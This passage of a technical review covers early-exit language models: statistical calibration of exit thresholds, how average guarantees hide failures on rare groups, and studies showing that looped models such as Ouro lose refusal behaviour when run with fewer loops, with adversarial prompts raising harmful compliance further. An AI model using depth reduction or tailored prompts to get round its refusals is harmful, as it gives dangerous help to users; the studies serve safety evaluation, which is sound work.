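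The unresolved cases also limit comparisons between designs. Elboher and colleagues tested two ResNet-18 versions on 420 cases each, one with a single exit after block 1 and the other with a single exit after block 2. The first had 121 SAFE, 109 UNSAFE and 190 UNKNOWN results, and the second had 85, 108 and 227. They count robustness as the SAFE share of the resolved cases, which gives 53% and 44%, and conclude that an earlier exit strengthens the guarantees. But there are enough UNKNOWN cases that resolving them could reverse the order. The results do show that the earlier exit made more cases provable within the time limit.

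It is also hard to tell from the failures which exit is weakest. On LeNet-5, every failure the solver found was at exit 1, even for images that normally leave later. Since the search starts at exit 1 and stops at the first failure, later exits may have had failures too.

A SAFE result covers every image within distance ε of one given image, for one set of weights and thresholds, which is more than any number of forced runs could establish for that region. It does not show that the original answer w was correct or extend to other images in the test set or new ones. The regions can also be very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file with 256 levels, so the region in the CIFAR-100 proofs contains no other image that such a file could store. Fog, blur and sensor noise, which caused the wrong exits in the corruption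 experiments, change images far more than that. At ε = 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, all 25 CIFAR-100 images were UNSAFE, both with and without early exits.

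## Language models that exit early under a statistical guarantee

Formal verification gives certainty about a tiny region around one input. The operator of a language model usually needs a weaker guarantee that covers far more inputs, such as an assurance that early exits will seldom change the output on future requests. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to get such a guarantee from a sample of prompts. Its system, CALM, lets a model stop at a different layer for each token and chooses the exit threshold with a statistical test.

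### Exiting token by token

CALM runs on T5, a language model whose encoder processes the input text once and whose decoder then generates the output one token at a time. In the main experiments, the decoder had eight layers, each with an exit, and computation for each token stopped at the first layer where the token's confidence score reached the threshold λ.

Schuster and colleagues compared three confidence scores:

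- The softmax margin, introduced earlier for classifiers, is here the gap between the two most likely tokens.
- State saturation is the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a layer. A value near 1 means that the layer hardly changed the state's direction.
- A small trained classifier estimates the chance that this layer's top token is also the last layer's. It learns this while the rest of the network stays frozen.

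The margin takes a lot of arithmetic because it requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every exit, while the other two take very little.

Early exit leaves gaps in a language model's hidden states, a problem image classifiers don't have. To compute a new token, each decoder layer uses the hidden states of all earlier tokens at that depth, but a token that exited at layer 2 has no states at later layers. CALM copies the layer-2 state to every skipped layer. To measure the effect of copying, Schuster and colleagues used an ideal rule that stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the last layer's, so any loss had to come from the copying. They scored news summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share. The full decoder scored 38.32, and the ideal rule scored 38.24 with an average of 1.53 layers. In that test, each skipped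 layer applied its own weights to the copied state. When they instead copied the results of the exit layer's weights, the score fell to 23.02.

A wrong token does more harm near the start of a text, where more tokens follow it. CALM can therefore lower the threshold as the output grows:

λₜ = 0.9λ + 0.1 exp(−τt/N)

where t is the token's position, N is the maximum length and τ sets the speed of the decline. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.72.

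### From a calibration set to a threshold

Let D be a measure of how far two texts differ, from 0 for no difference to 1. CALM's guarantee is

P(average of D(early output, full output) ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε

The average is over future prompts, and the probability is over the random choice of calibration set. With ε = 0.05, up to one calibration set in twenty may produce a threshold that violates the tolerance δ, and the operator can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

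This version doesn't require reference answers because it compares the early output with the full path's output. When reference answers are available, D can instead measure how much worse the early output scores against them than the full output does. If the early output scores better, D is zero rather than negative.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect n prompts at random from the same source as the future ones.
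2. List the candidate thresholds from strict to lenient, for example 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and so on.
3. Generate each prompt's output on the full path and again with early exits at the first threshold. Call the average difference Ê.
4. Compute p = exp(−2n × max(0, δ − Ê)²). If the true average were above δ, a sample average this low would have a probability of at most p. This is Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1.
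5. If p ≤ ε, accept the threshold and test the next one. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed. If none passed, set λ to 1, which means the full path for every token.

Testing many thresholds would normally raise the chance that a bad one passes by luck. The fixed order prevents this, because the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens with probability at most ε. The method comes from a general framework called Learn-then-Test.

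Step 3 is a forced run, so it supplies the comparison that ordinary exit logs lack.

Suppose n = 1,000, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. A threshold passes if Ê lies below δ by a margin of at least

√(ln(1/ε) / 2n) = √(3.00 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

so the observed average can be at most about 0.011. With invented results, the test might run like this:

| Threshold | Observed average difference | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
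| 0.95 | 0.002 | 0.010 | pass |
| 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.021 | pass |
| 0.85 | 0.010 | 0.041 | pass |
| 0.80 | 0.030 | 0.449 | fail |

The operator uses 0.85. The threshold of 0.80 fails even though its observed average is below the tolerance, because Hoeffding's bound can't rule out that the sample was lucky. With 100 prompts the margin would be 0.122, so no threshold could pass even if the outputs never differed. Passing in that case would require at least 600 prompts.

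Tighter bounds than Hoeffding's exist, and Schuster and colleagues used one in practice. If each loss is either 0 or 1, the p-value can be calculated exactly from the binomial distribution. *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control* (Ringel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) does this. By that calculation, 30 differences in 1,000 give a p-value of about 0.001, and up to 38 would pass. The threshold of 0.80 would then have failed because Hoeffding's bound is loose, and the failure would not be evidence that the threshold is unsafe.

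### Speed-ups in 2022 and since

Schuster and colleagues calibrated CALM on 80% of their data and tested it on the rest, 50 times for each tolerance, with ε = 0.05. The softmax margin allowed the decoder to skip the most layers:

| Task | Layers at δ = 0.1 | Speed-up | Layers at δ = 0.25 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 5.73 of 8 | 1.41× | 2.62 of 8 | 2.57× |
| English to French | 3.35 of 8 | 2.01× | 1.76 of 8 | 2.83× |
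| Question answering | 1.65 of 8 | 1.63× | 1.03 of 8 | 1.88× |

Question answering sped up less because its answers averaged five tokens, so much of the time went to the encoder, which always runs in full. The largest speed-up, 3.53×, was on summarization, with a tolerance of 0.05 measured against reference texts.

Running fewer layers did not always reduce computation. On summaries at δ = 0.1, using the margin to decide when to exit more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic, because the whole vocabulary had to be scored at every exit point. The model was still faster, since hardware can do much of this work in parallel. The trained classifier ran an average of 7.16 layers and gave a nearly identical speed-up of 1.42×, with about the same arithmetic as the full decoder. State saturation skipped no layers at that setting.

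Copied states were more harmful in other models. Shan, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models*, tested decoder-only Llama models. Early exit worked on short texts, but on long ones the models tended to repeat tokens and fail to stop, even when each token exited at its ideal layer. CALM's longest outputs were summaries of about 80 tokens, so the 2022 result is weak evidence about longer texts.

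*River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) compared four ways of dealing with the missing states on a small Llama model: copying states, recomputing them when a later token needs them, hiding the affected tokens from deeper layers, and forbidding a token to go deeper than the one before it. All four lost accuracy or gave up much of the theoretical saving. Shen and Zou instead send an exiting token through compressed copies of the remaining layers, which fill in the states as they run. This made generation 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast on mathematics and programming tasks. But the compressed layers also produce the token, so a test of the original model does not cover that path.

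### Calibrating with fewer prompts

CALM's experiments used about 8,000 calibration prompts for some tasks, which many operators don't have. Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, repeated the experiments with 100 and 1,000 prompts. They replaced the sequence of tests with an upper confidence bound, a number that the true risk stays below with high probability, and chose the lowest threshold for which the bound was within the tolerance at that threshold and every stricter one. This method also assumes that predictions improve on average from each exit to the next. Prompts on which the early output is better than the full one lower the bound. With the same guarantee, the model skipped more layers than under CALM's test, and the advantage was largest with 100 prompts.

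They also studied a weaker promise, in which the risk stays below δ on average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn. For losses of at most 1, the threshold then only has to satisfy

n/(n + 1) × Ê + 1/(n + 1) ≤ δ

With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, four errors in 100 are acceptable, whereas under Hoeffding's bound even zero errors would be too many. In exchange, the operator has less protection against an unlucky sample.

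Four image networks tested on ImageNet photographs ran an average of 61% fewer layers under the weaker guarantee and 46% fewer under one that holds with 90% probability. Both results used 100 calibration images and a tolerance of five percentage points of extra error. Strict tolerances can remove the benefit. In an experiment on labelling every pixel of street scenes, no layers could be skipped at a tolerance of 0.01 on the quality of the predicted probabilities.

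### What an average can hide

Suppose early exits always fail on one group, 1% of all prompts, and never change the output on the rest. A calibration set of 1,000 contains about ten prompts from the group, so the observed average is about 0.01, p is about 0.041, and the threshold passes. The guarantee is correct because the true average is below 0.05, yet every prompt in the group gets a bad answer. The group might be prompts in a rare language, or harmful requests that the full model refuses but a shallower path answers.

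A larger calibration set makes this worse in one respect, because it estimates the 0.01 more precisely and the threshold then passes more easily. In general, if a group's share of the inputs is g, an average limit of δ allows a risk of up to δ/g within the group. With δ = 0.05, the early exits could fail on a quarter of a group that makes up 20% of the inputs, and on every input in a group that makes up 5% or less. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which concerns language models' calls to outside tools, derives the same factor of 1/g.

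The measure used to compare outputs can also hide failures. "The drug is safe for children" and "The drug is not safe for children" share six words in the same order, so their ROUGE-L score is 0.92 out of 1. An early exit that drops the "not" would add only 0.08 to that prompt's loss.

Every such system has some inputs that exit earliest. Ringel and colleagues tested this group with classifiers that receive their input piece by piece and may answer before the end. The loss is 1 if the classifier stops early and is wrong but would have been right with the whole input. They used CALM-style calibration with a target average loss of at most 10%. On the Crop data set, the average loss was 8.6% overall but 17.1% among the fifth of inputs that stopped earliest. On one of the five data sets, however, the average loss for the earliest fifth was only 0.4%.

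Ringel and colleagues' remedy is to set a separate threshold for each time step. They use half of the calibration data to choose thresholds that keep the loss within the target among all inputs stopped so far. They use the other half to test those thresholds, starting with a rule that can stop only at the last step and adding earlier steps one at a time until a test fails. On Crop, this reduced the loss among the earliest fifth of inputs to stop to 5.7%, and the classifier needed 45% of each input instead of 58%. But on questions about long documents, the language model had to process 83% of the text instead of 48%. The guarantee covers all inputs stopped by a given time, taken together. Ringel and colleagues say a useful guarantee for each stopping time, or for each input, is impossible without unrealistic assumptions.

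An operator who knows which groups matter can calibrate each one separately. By Hoeffding's bound, each group needs at least 600 prompts at the settings used above. For a group that makes up 1% of the prompts, a random sample would need about 60,000 prompts to include that many. Collecting prompts from the group directly needs fewer prompts, but it only works for groups that someone has already identified.

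*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows how guarantees by group can reduce the share of questions answered, in a related setting where a model may decline to answer. With a single threshold, the model answered 85% of questions but exceeded its risk limit in 11% of trials. With separate thresholds by subject and difficulty, it never exceeded the limit but answered only 48%. When the mix of questions became harder, the single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while thresholds set by group kept risk at or near the limit. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) develops guarantees by group for models that can shorten their reasoning. Guarantees that hold only on average over inputs are still common, however. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*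 (2026) gives one for a whole cascade by dividing the allowed error among its stages.

### Early exit as protection against bad context

CALM requires early exits to match the full model. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) considers cases where the full model is the wrong standard. A user may supply worked examples with wrong labels or a misleading document, which tend to corrupt the later layers' answers even when an intermediate layer had the right one. The paper therefore compares the early answer with the answer the same model gives without any context. If no layer reaches the threshold for exiting, the system discards the context and runs the full model on the question alone.

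The loss is now −1 when the context helps, 1 when it hurts and 0 otherwise. Because risk does not fall steadily as the threshold rises, the upper confidence bound of *Fast yet Safe* is not valid here, and Wynn and colleagues return to Learn-then-Test. That framework requires losses between 0 and 1. CALM meets this requirement by setting negative losses to zero, but Wynn and colleagues rescale the loss to (loss + 1)/2 and the tolerance likewise, from 0.05 to 0.525. Suppose context hurts on 100 of 1,000 prompts and helps on 200. With negative losses set to zero, the average loss is 0.10, and the threshold fails because this exceeds the tolerance of 0.05. With rescaling, the average is 0.45, and the threshold passes because this is well below 0.525.

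The tests covered eight classification tasks on four Llama models and one question-answering task on T5, and the average risk stayed within the target throughout. At a tolerance of 0.05, the classification models ran 53% fewer layers on average than with negative losses set to zero. The system discarded the context for 3.0% of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of answerable questions. When it discarded a misleading passage, the answer without context was better 71% of the time. For the other 97% of questions with a misleading passage, the answer came from a layer that had processed the passage.

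Rescaling also lets gains on helpful context offset losses on harmful context, as the example with 100 prompts shows. Wynn and colleagues report that on some tasks no threshold both limited the harm and kept the gains. They write that the method gives no strong guarantee for particular worst-case prompts. They leave to future work rare violations with serious consequences and differences between validation and deployment data.

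### When the calibration data no longer match

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Some of the clearest evidence of what happens when this assumption fails comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) used the calibration method to decide when to stop this reasoning, rather than at which layer to exit. One threshold stops the model when it is confident, and a second stops it when its confidence is growing too slowly for a solution to be likely.

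Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, measured how well such rules transfer between benchmarks. They count a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but not after stopping early. In one case, a model had the right answer to an arithmetic problem after 512 tokens and used another 548 to confirm it. Stopping at 512 would have been safe, but stopping at 256 would have lost the question. They calibrated rules to lose at most 5% of questions on one benchmark and then applied them to another. The loss exceeded 5% in 18 of 44 pairs, and recalibrating on the new benchmark brought it back under the limit in every pair.

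The size of the change limits the damage in theory. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* gives the bound

risk on new inputs ≤ δ + TV(old, new)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any event. With δ = 0.05 and a distance of 0.10, the risk can reach 0.15. An operator rarely knows the distance, so the bound mainly shows why recalibration is necessary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. This needs an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become, and large weights call for larger calibration sets. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) recommends calibrating on ordinary data and on deliberately shifted data, then using the stricter of the two thresholds. That rule produced the fewest violations in its experiments, though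 the authors noticed this only afterwards and ask for confirmation on other shifts.

Another approach is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that fixed thresholds exceeded their error limits in 60% to 88% of cases under distribution shift. An online rule that tightens the threshold after too many errors and relaxes it after few keeps the long-run average error near the target. However, the rule needs feedback on which answers were right, and it does not guarantee the error rate over any particular stretch of time.

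The retuning method of *Beyond Greedy Exits* works without such feedback. It tries out ten thresholds between 0.5 and 1 on live inputs and increasingly uses those with the best record. The reward for each attempt is the confidence multiplied by a learned reliability score, minus a penalty for every layer run. The reliability score is needed because confidence can be high when the answer is wrong. At the fourth layer of a BERT model, about 12% of inputs had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong one of two answers. Across its tasks the method ran 1.70 to 2.10 times as fast as the full models, with a reported loss of under 2%. In the test on noisy images mentioned earlier, the full model scored 36.4 at the strongest noise on a standard measure of word overlap, the adaptive method 35.0 and CALM 31.5. However, the theoretical guarantee assumes that the reliability score is accurate. The network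 learns that score before deployment, so a shift in the inputs can make it wrong as well, and the system cannot detect this without correct answers.

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, do without calibration data altogether. Their rule tracks a signal such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, and places small imaginary bets that the signal will be above its recent trend. The stake starts at 1 and changes by

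Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + bet × change in the signal's favour)

If the signal has no real upward tendency, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the model stops and answers once the stake reaches 20. A second stake, placed on the signal declining, determines when the model gives up. Lee and colleagues tested three models on four sets of mathematics problems. With at most half the usual tokens, their rule averaged 57.4% accuracy, against 44.1% for the best rule calibrated on 50 problems. When giving up was not an option, the gap was smaller, with 56.7% against 54.5%. But α only limits false alarms about the signal, and a model that settles firmly on a wrong answer produces the same rising signal as one that settles on the right answer.

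Dong and colleagues add a periodic audit to their procedure to check an exit rule on current traffic. The operator runs a labelled sample of requests both with the rule and with full reasoning, and recalibrates if the share of lost questions exceeds the target.

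## Looped language models run at reduced depth

A guarantee that holds on average can fail for some groups of inputs, and harmful requests may be one of them. Looped language models allow a direct test because an operator can run fewer loops without changing any weights, and the models often still write fluent answers. In October 2026, two research groups measured how the safety of these models changes with depth, and their results seem at first to conflict.

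### Loops and the exit gate

A looped, or recurrent-depth, language model applies one block of layers several times. If x is the input and hₖ is the hidden state after k loops, then

hₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, x)

Every loop applies the function f with the same weights, and after the last loop an output layer turns the state into probabilities for the next token. For example, let f(h, x) = 0.5h + x, with x = 1 and h₀ = 0. The states after the first four loops are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. Each loop brings the state closer to 2, so stopping after two loops gives a rougher version of the same result. The states of a language model may not converge this way.

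*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of models that run their whole stack of layers four times. The smaller has 24 layers and 1.4 billion weights, and the larger has 48 layers and 2.6 billion. Each comes in a base version and a "Thinking" version with extra training on worked reasoning. Huginn-0125, an earlier model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, has fixed layers at the start and end and repeats only the middle ones, an average of 32 times during training.

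The number of loops can change after training because every loop uses the same weights. The state also stays the same size, so the same output layer can make predictions from it after any loop. Ouro's training scored next-token predictions at all four depths, so the model had some training in predicting from the earlier ones. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller base model scored 41% with one loop, 60% with two and 67% with three or four. It scored 64% with eight loops, twice the number used in most of its training.

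Ouro can also choose its own depth. After loop t, a small exit gate outputs λₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by loop n is

CDF(n) = 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the last loop takes whatever remains. The model stops at the first loop where this total reaches a threshold q. If the gate gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 after the first three loops, the totals are 0.10, 0.55 and 0.82. The model then runs two loops at q = 0.5, three at q = 0.8 and four at q = 0.9.

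In the gate's final training stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and taught the gate when another loop was worthwhile. The target probability of continuing was

w = σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005))

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the improvement is the fall in next-token prediction error from one more loop, or zero if the error did not fall. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no improvement gives 0.44. The formula takes no account of whether a request is harmful.

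A gate can choose which loop's output to use while every loop still runs, and results from that setup may not hold for a model that skips loops. In *CHASE*, Yu, Matsuo and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between the two in looped state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text from token to token. When the gate only selected an output, accuracy improved over a fixed depth, but the model saved no computation. When tokens skipped the deeper loops, the summaries in those loops lacked those tokens, and predictions became much worse. After further training with these gaps, the model used about half the loops, and its prediction error was within a few percent of the full model's.

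### Ouro's own safety test

Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 330 harmful prompts from the HEx-PHI collection at every depth from one loop to eight. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they measured the share that scored 5. For both model sizes, answers became safer as the number of loops rose, even beyond four loops, where scores on ordinary benchmarks tended to decline. At four loops, three answers from the smaller Thinking model (0.9%) and one from the larger (0.3%) scored 5.

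The test had no harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. Zhu and colleagues also compared the hidden states for 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions that began with "How to". As the number of loops increased, the two groups moved apart along the directions in which the states varied most. Most of the unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between the groups. They suggest that a shallow model answers unsafely because it has difficulty telling harmful questions from harmless ones.

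The paper presents q as a single setting that controls both computation and "safety strictness". An operator who uses q to save computation therefore also makes the model less safe.

### Refusals at each number of loops

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this loss in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*. They write that no earlier work had measured safety against the number of loops in such models. This overlooks the HEx-PHI test, though their study is much more thorough. They tested all four Ouro models and Huginn on 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts from public collections. A hundred of the harmless prompts match harmful ones by topic, so a model can't tell them apart by topic alone.

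Azizi and colleagues used a forced run at each depth, having checked that a gated exit at the same loop gives the same computation in Ouro. A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. Their main measure is the refusal gap:

refusal gap = P(refuse | harmful prompt) − P(refuse | harmless prompt)

With all four loops, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refused 87.3% of harmful prompts and 4.6% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.827. The gap is zero for a model that refuses every prompt or none. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful prompts that receive real help. Task ability was measured on 120 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions.

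| Model | Loops | Refusal gap | Harmful compliance | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 1 | 0.264 | 27.0% | 43.3% |
| | 2 | 0.565 | 23.6% | 70.0% |
| | 3 | 0.726 | 11.7% | 71.7% |
| | 4 | 0.737 | 7.9% | 78.3% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 1 | 0.133 | 62.2% | 30.8% |
| | 2 | 0.644 | 20.5% | 69.2% |
| | 3 | 0.785 | 5.4% | 79.2% |
| | 4 | 0.827 | 3.8% | 77.5% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 1 | 0.463 | 34.4% | 51.7% |
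| | 2 | 0.801 | 5.4% | 78.3% |
| | 3 | 0.815 | 3.8% | 78.3% |
| | 4 | 0.834 | 3.5% | 80.0% |

The most striking result came from running Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with two loops instead of four. It kept 89% of its maths accuracy, solving 83 problems instead of 93, but its harmful compliance rose from 3.8% to 20.5%, or from 10 requests to 53. An operator who checked only the maths might well accept that setting. The larger Thinking model lost very little at two loops, and its harmful compliance rose sharply only at one.

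Fewer loops also make the writing worse. A model run at reduced depth may repeat on-topic phrases without refusing or offering anything useful, and an automatic judge may count this as help. Azizi and colleagues dropped answers in which more than 25% of three-word sequences repeated earlier ones, or more than 2% of neighbouring word pairs were the same word twice. At two loops, 99.2% of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking's answers to harmful prompts passed this filter. At one loop, only 98 of 260 passed, so the 62.2% in the table describes a small and possibly unrepresentative subset. The single-loop result for Ouro-2.6B-Thinking is much more reliable because 96.2% of its answers passed.

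To check that the effect did not come from one way of testing, they measured it in four ways:

- Plain generation lets the model write up to a fixed length.
- A forced answer cuts off the model's reasoning and scores only the answer that follows.
- Equal length trims each prompt's answers to the shortest one the model gave at any depth.
- Scoring without generation compares the probability of a sentence that begins to comply with that of a refusal.

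The three measurements that use generated text gave refusal gaps within 0.035 of one another at two or more loops, and within 0.156 at one loop. Results from the measurement without generated text varied by model. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking preferred the complying sentence on 40.5% of harmful prompts at full depth and 77.0% at one loop, while the figure for harmless prompts hardly changed. For Ouro-1.4B, the average preference shifted towards complying on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones, but the share of harmful prompts on which it preferred to comply did not rise. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking showed no effect.

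Cutting Ouro-1.4B-Thinking from four loops to two raised its rate of harmful compliance by between 14 and 17 percentage points in every test. The ratio between the two rates is less certain because the rate at full depth is so low. The rate at two loops was 5.3 times the rate at four in the main test, about 6 times with a larger judge from the same family, 9 times with equal lengths, and 3 times when the model sampled its words at random.

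Azizi and colleagues also argue that refusal is lost faster than task ability. At one loop, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking kept 16% of its refusal gap and 40% of its maths accuracy, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 5 to 43 points. The other two models in the table also lost more of their refusal gap than of their maths accuracy, but their intervals include zero. Each accuracy figure comes from 120 problems, so it is uncertain by roughly seven to nine points either way.

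Whether task accuracy or refusal behaviour declines first also depends on how hard the task is. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking with two loops kept 83% of its full-depth score on a set of olympiad problems, 70% on graduate-level questions and 54% on a 2025 mathematics competition. At that depth it kept 78% of its refusal gap. With one loop, its olympiad score fell from 71.6% to 2.2%. Grade-school maths was a poor indicator of the lost refusals partly because it is easy. An operator who tested with harder problems would have had more reason to reject the shallow setting.

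### Harm detection without refusal

Zhu and colleagues suggest that a shallow model might fail to refuse because it does not detect that a request is harmful. Azizi and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states. They scored how well the probe separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the probe scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four.

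The information is therefore present almost from the start. This need not contradict the plots in the Ouro paper, because those show only the directions of greatest variation and a probe can use any direction. However, a probe can succeed on information that the model does not use. A probe still scored 0.975 on an ordinary model cut to half its layers, even though that model could solve almost no maths problems.

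Azizi and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing the hidden states. They identified a direction in these states that is associated with refusing. After one loop, this direction was quite different from its final form in the two smaller models, but much closer to it in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which also kept the most refusals. When they removed the direction from Ouro-1.4B at full depth, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13%, so refusal in that model clearly depends on it. In the two Thinking models, refusals fell only from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%, so many of their refusals must depend on something else.

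Restoring the direction at one loop made Ouro-1.4B-Thinking refuse harmful prompts far more often than harmless ones. In the other two models, it increased refusals of both by similar amounts, so it is unsuitable as a general repair.

### Exit gates and routers as safeguards

Ouro's exit gate runs about the same number of loops on harmful and harmless requests, so it does not protect users by running longer on harmful ones. On Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, at the setting that exits earliest, it stopped after an average of 2.44 loops on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. The difference was at most 0.06 loops across all models and thresholds. This is unsurprising, since the gate learned only from prediction error.

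Azizi and colleagues' detailed results are more favourable to the gate than their conclusion that it does not help. On Ouro-1.4B, the gate kept a refusal gap of 0.703 with 46% of the full computation, close to the 0.712 at full depth. Stopping every prompt at a fixed depth would have given a gap of about 0.466 for the same computation. On the Thinking models, the gate did about as well as a fixed cut-off. The gate evidently chose better stopping points on Ouro-1.4B, though it gave harmful prompts no more loops on average.

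A router could instead choose the depth for each request. A router with perfect hindsight about each prompt would reach a gap of 0.896 on Ouro-1.4B with an average of only 1.5 loops. Azizi and colleagues also simulated a router given only the correct label for each prompt, harmful or harmless, with one depth for each label. It did little better than a single depth for every prompt, and they take this as evidence that routing by harmfulness cannot work.

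That result depends heavily on the mix of prompts. The limit on the average number of loops applies to a test set in which 57% of prompts are harmful, so running all of those at full depth takes up most of the allowed loops. Harmful requests are probably much rarer in ordinary use. Based on the figures for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, running harmful prompts for four loops and harmless ones for two would give a refusal gap of 0.873 − 0.062 = 0.811, compared with 0.827 at full depth. If 1% of requests were harmful, the average would be 2.02 loops. The high probe scores suggest that a detector could identify harmful requests from the first loop's state, but any it missed would run at the less safe depth.

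### Ordinary models and Huginn

Removing computation damages any model, so for comparison Azizi and colleagues deleted layers from Qwen3-1.7B, a model of similar size without loops. With a quarter of its layers deleted, it solved at most one maths problem in 120 and refused most harmless requests. With only two of its 28 layers deleted, it kept 63% of its maths accuracy and 89% of its refusal gap. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with one layer deleted, also kept more of its refusal gap than of its accuracy. Both differences were larger than chance would readily explain. The looped models showed the opposite pattern, keeping more of their accuracy than of their refusal gap.

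The comparison is somewhat unfair because Ouro was trained to make predictions after every loop, while the ordinary Qwen models were not trained to work with layers missing. After two layers were deleted, only 35% of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to harmful prompts passed the text filter. An ordinary model trained with early exits would be a closer match to Ouro.

Huginn is a second looped design. The released version helped with 45.5% of harmful prompts even at full depth, so Azizi and colleagues first gave it standard safety training, which scores only the last loop's output. Harmful compliance was then 3.1% at the full 32 loops and still only 4.0% at eight, but rose to 19.4% at four. At four loops, 83.5% of the answers still passed the text filter.

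This experiment also addresses a weakness in the Ouro results. Zhu and colleagues list mathematics, code, science and conversation for the last training stage of the Thinking models, and they describe no separate safety training. A model deliberately trained for safety might behave differently at low depth, but the Huginn results suggest that the problem can remain. All the models tested are small, with at most 3.5 billion weights. The larger Ouro models generally kept more of their refusals, but it is unknown how far this trend continues.

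### Plain and adversarial prompts

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, tested the two base Ouro models with plain harmful requests and with adversarial versions designed to get past refusals. They used four collections of harmful prompts and three automated ways of producing the adversarial versions, which they aimed at each of the four depths in turn. The table gives the percentage of answers that a classifier judged harmful:

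| Model | Prompts | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | Plain | 25.9 | 39.3 | 26.9 | 24.4 |
| | Adversarial | 29.9 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| Ouro-2.6B | Plain | 41.1 | 21.7 | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| | Adversarial | 48.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 71.5 |

With adversarial prompts, both models were least harmful at one loop, the opposite of Azizi and colleagues' main finding. The type of prompt explains much of this difference, since the two rows for each model come from the same weights and classifier. The results for plain prompts are closer to those of Azizi and colleagues. In both studies, Ouro-2.6B was safer with two loops than with one or three. But Wang and colleagues found almost no difference between one loop and four for Ouro-1.4B.

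The type of prompt can't be the whole explanation, because Azizi and colleagues also tried adversarial prompts. The strongest kind raised harmful compliance in Ouro-2.6B-Thinking to 71.7% with four loops and 83.0% with one, so compliance was still higher with fewer loops. In Ouro-1.4B, compliance reached 70.1% at full depth and no more than 72.1% at any depth. Azizi and colleagues' prompts used ready-made wording, whereas Wang and colleagues tailored theirs to Ouro.

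A possible explanation is that running fewer loops makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request but also less able to write a usable answer. With plain requests, the loss of refusals may matter more. If an adversarial prompt has already removed most refusals at full depth, there are few left to lose, and the main effect of fewer loops would be a less capable answer. This explanation fits the text quality in Azizi and colleagues' test, where 41% of Ouro-1.4B's answers to harmful prompts at one loop were too repetitive to count. Wang and colleagues kept all answers, but their classifier's instructions say not to count vague or very short ones as harmful, so broken text would lower the harmful rate.

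This works less well for the step from two loops to three on Ouro-1.4B, where the rate on adversarial prompts rose by 13 points although maths accuracy barely changed. The studies also used different judges and partly different prompts. Settling the question would require running the tailored prompts at every depth and counting refusals separately from answers that were merely useless.

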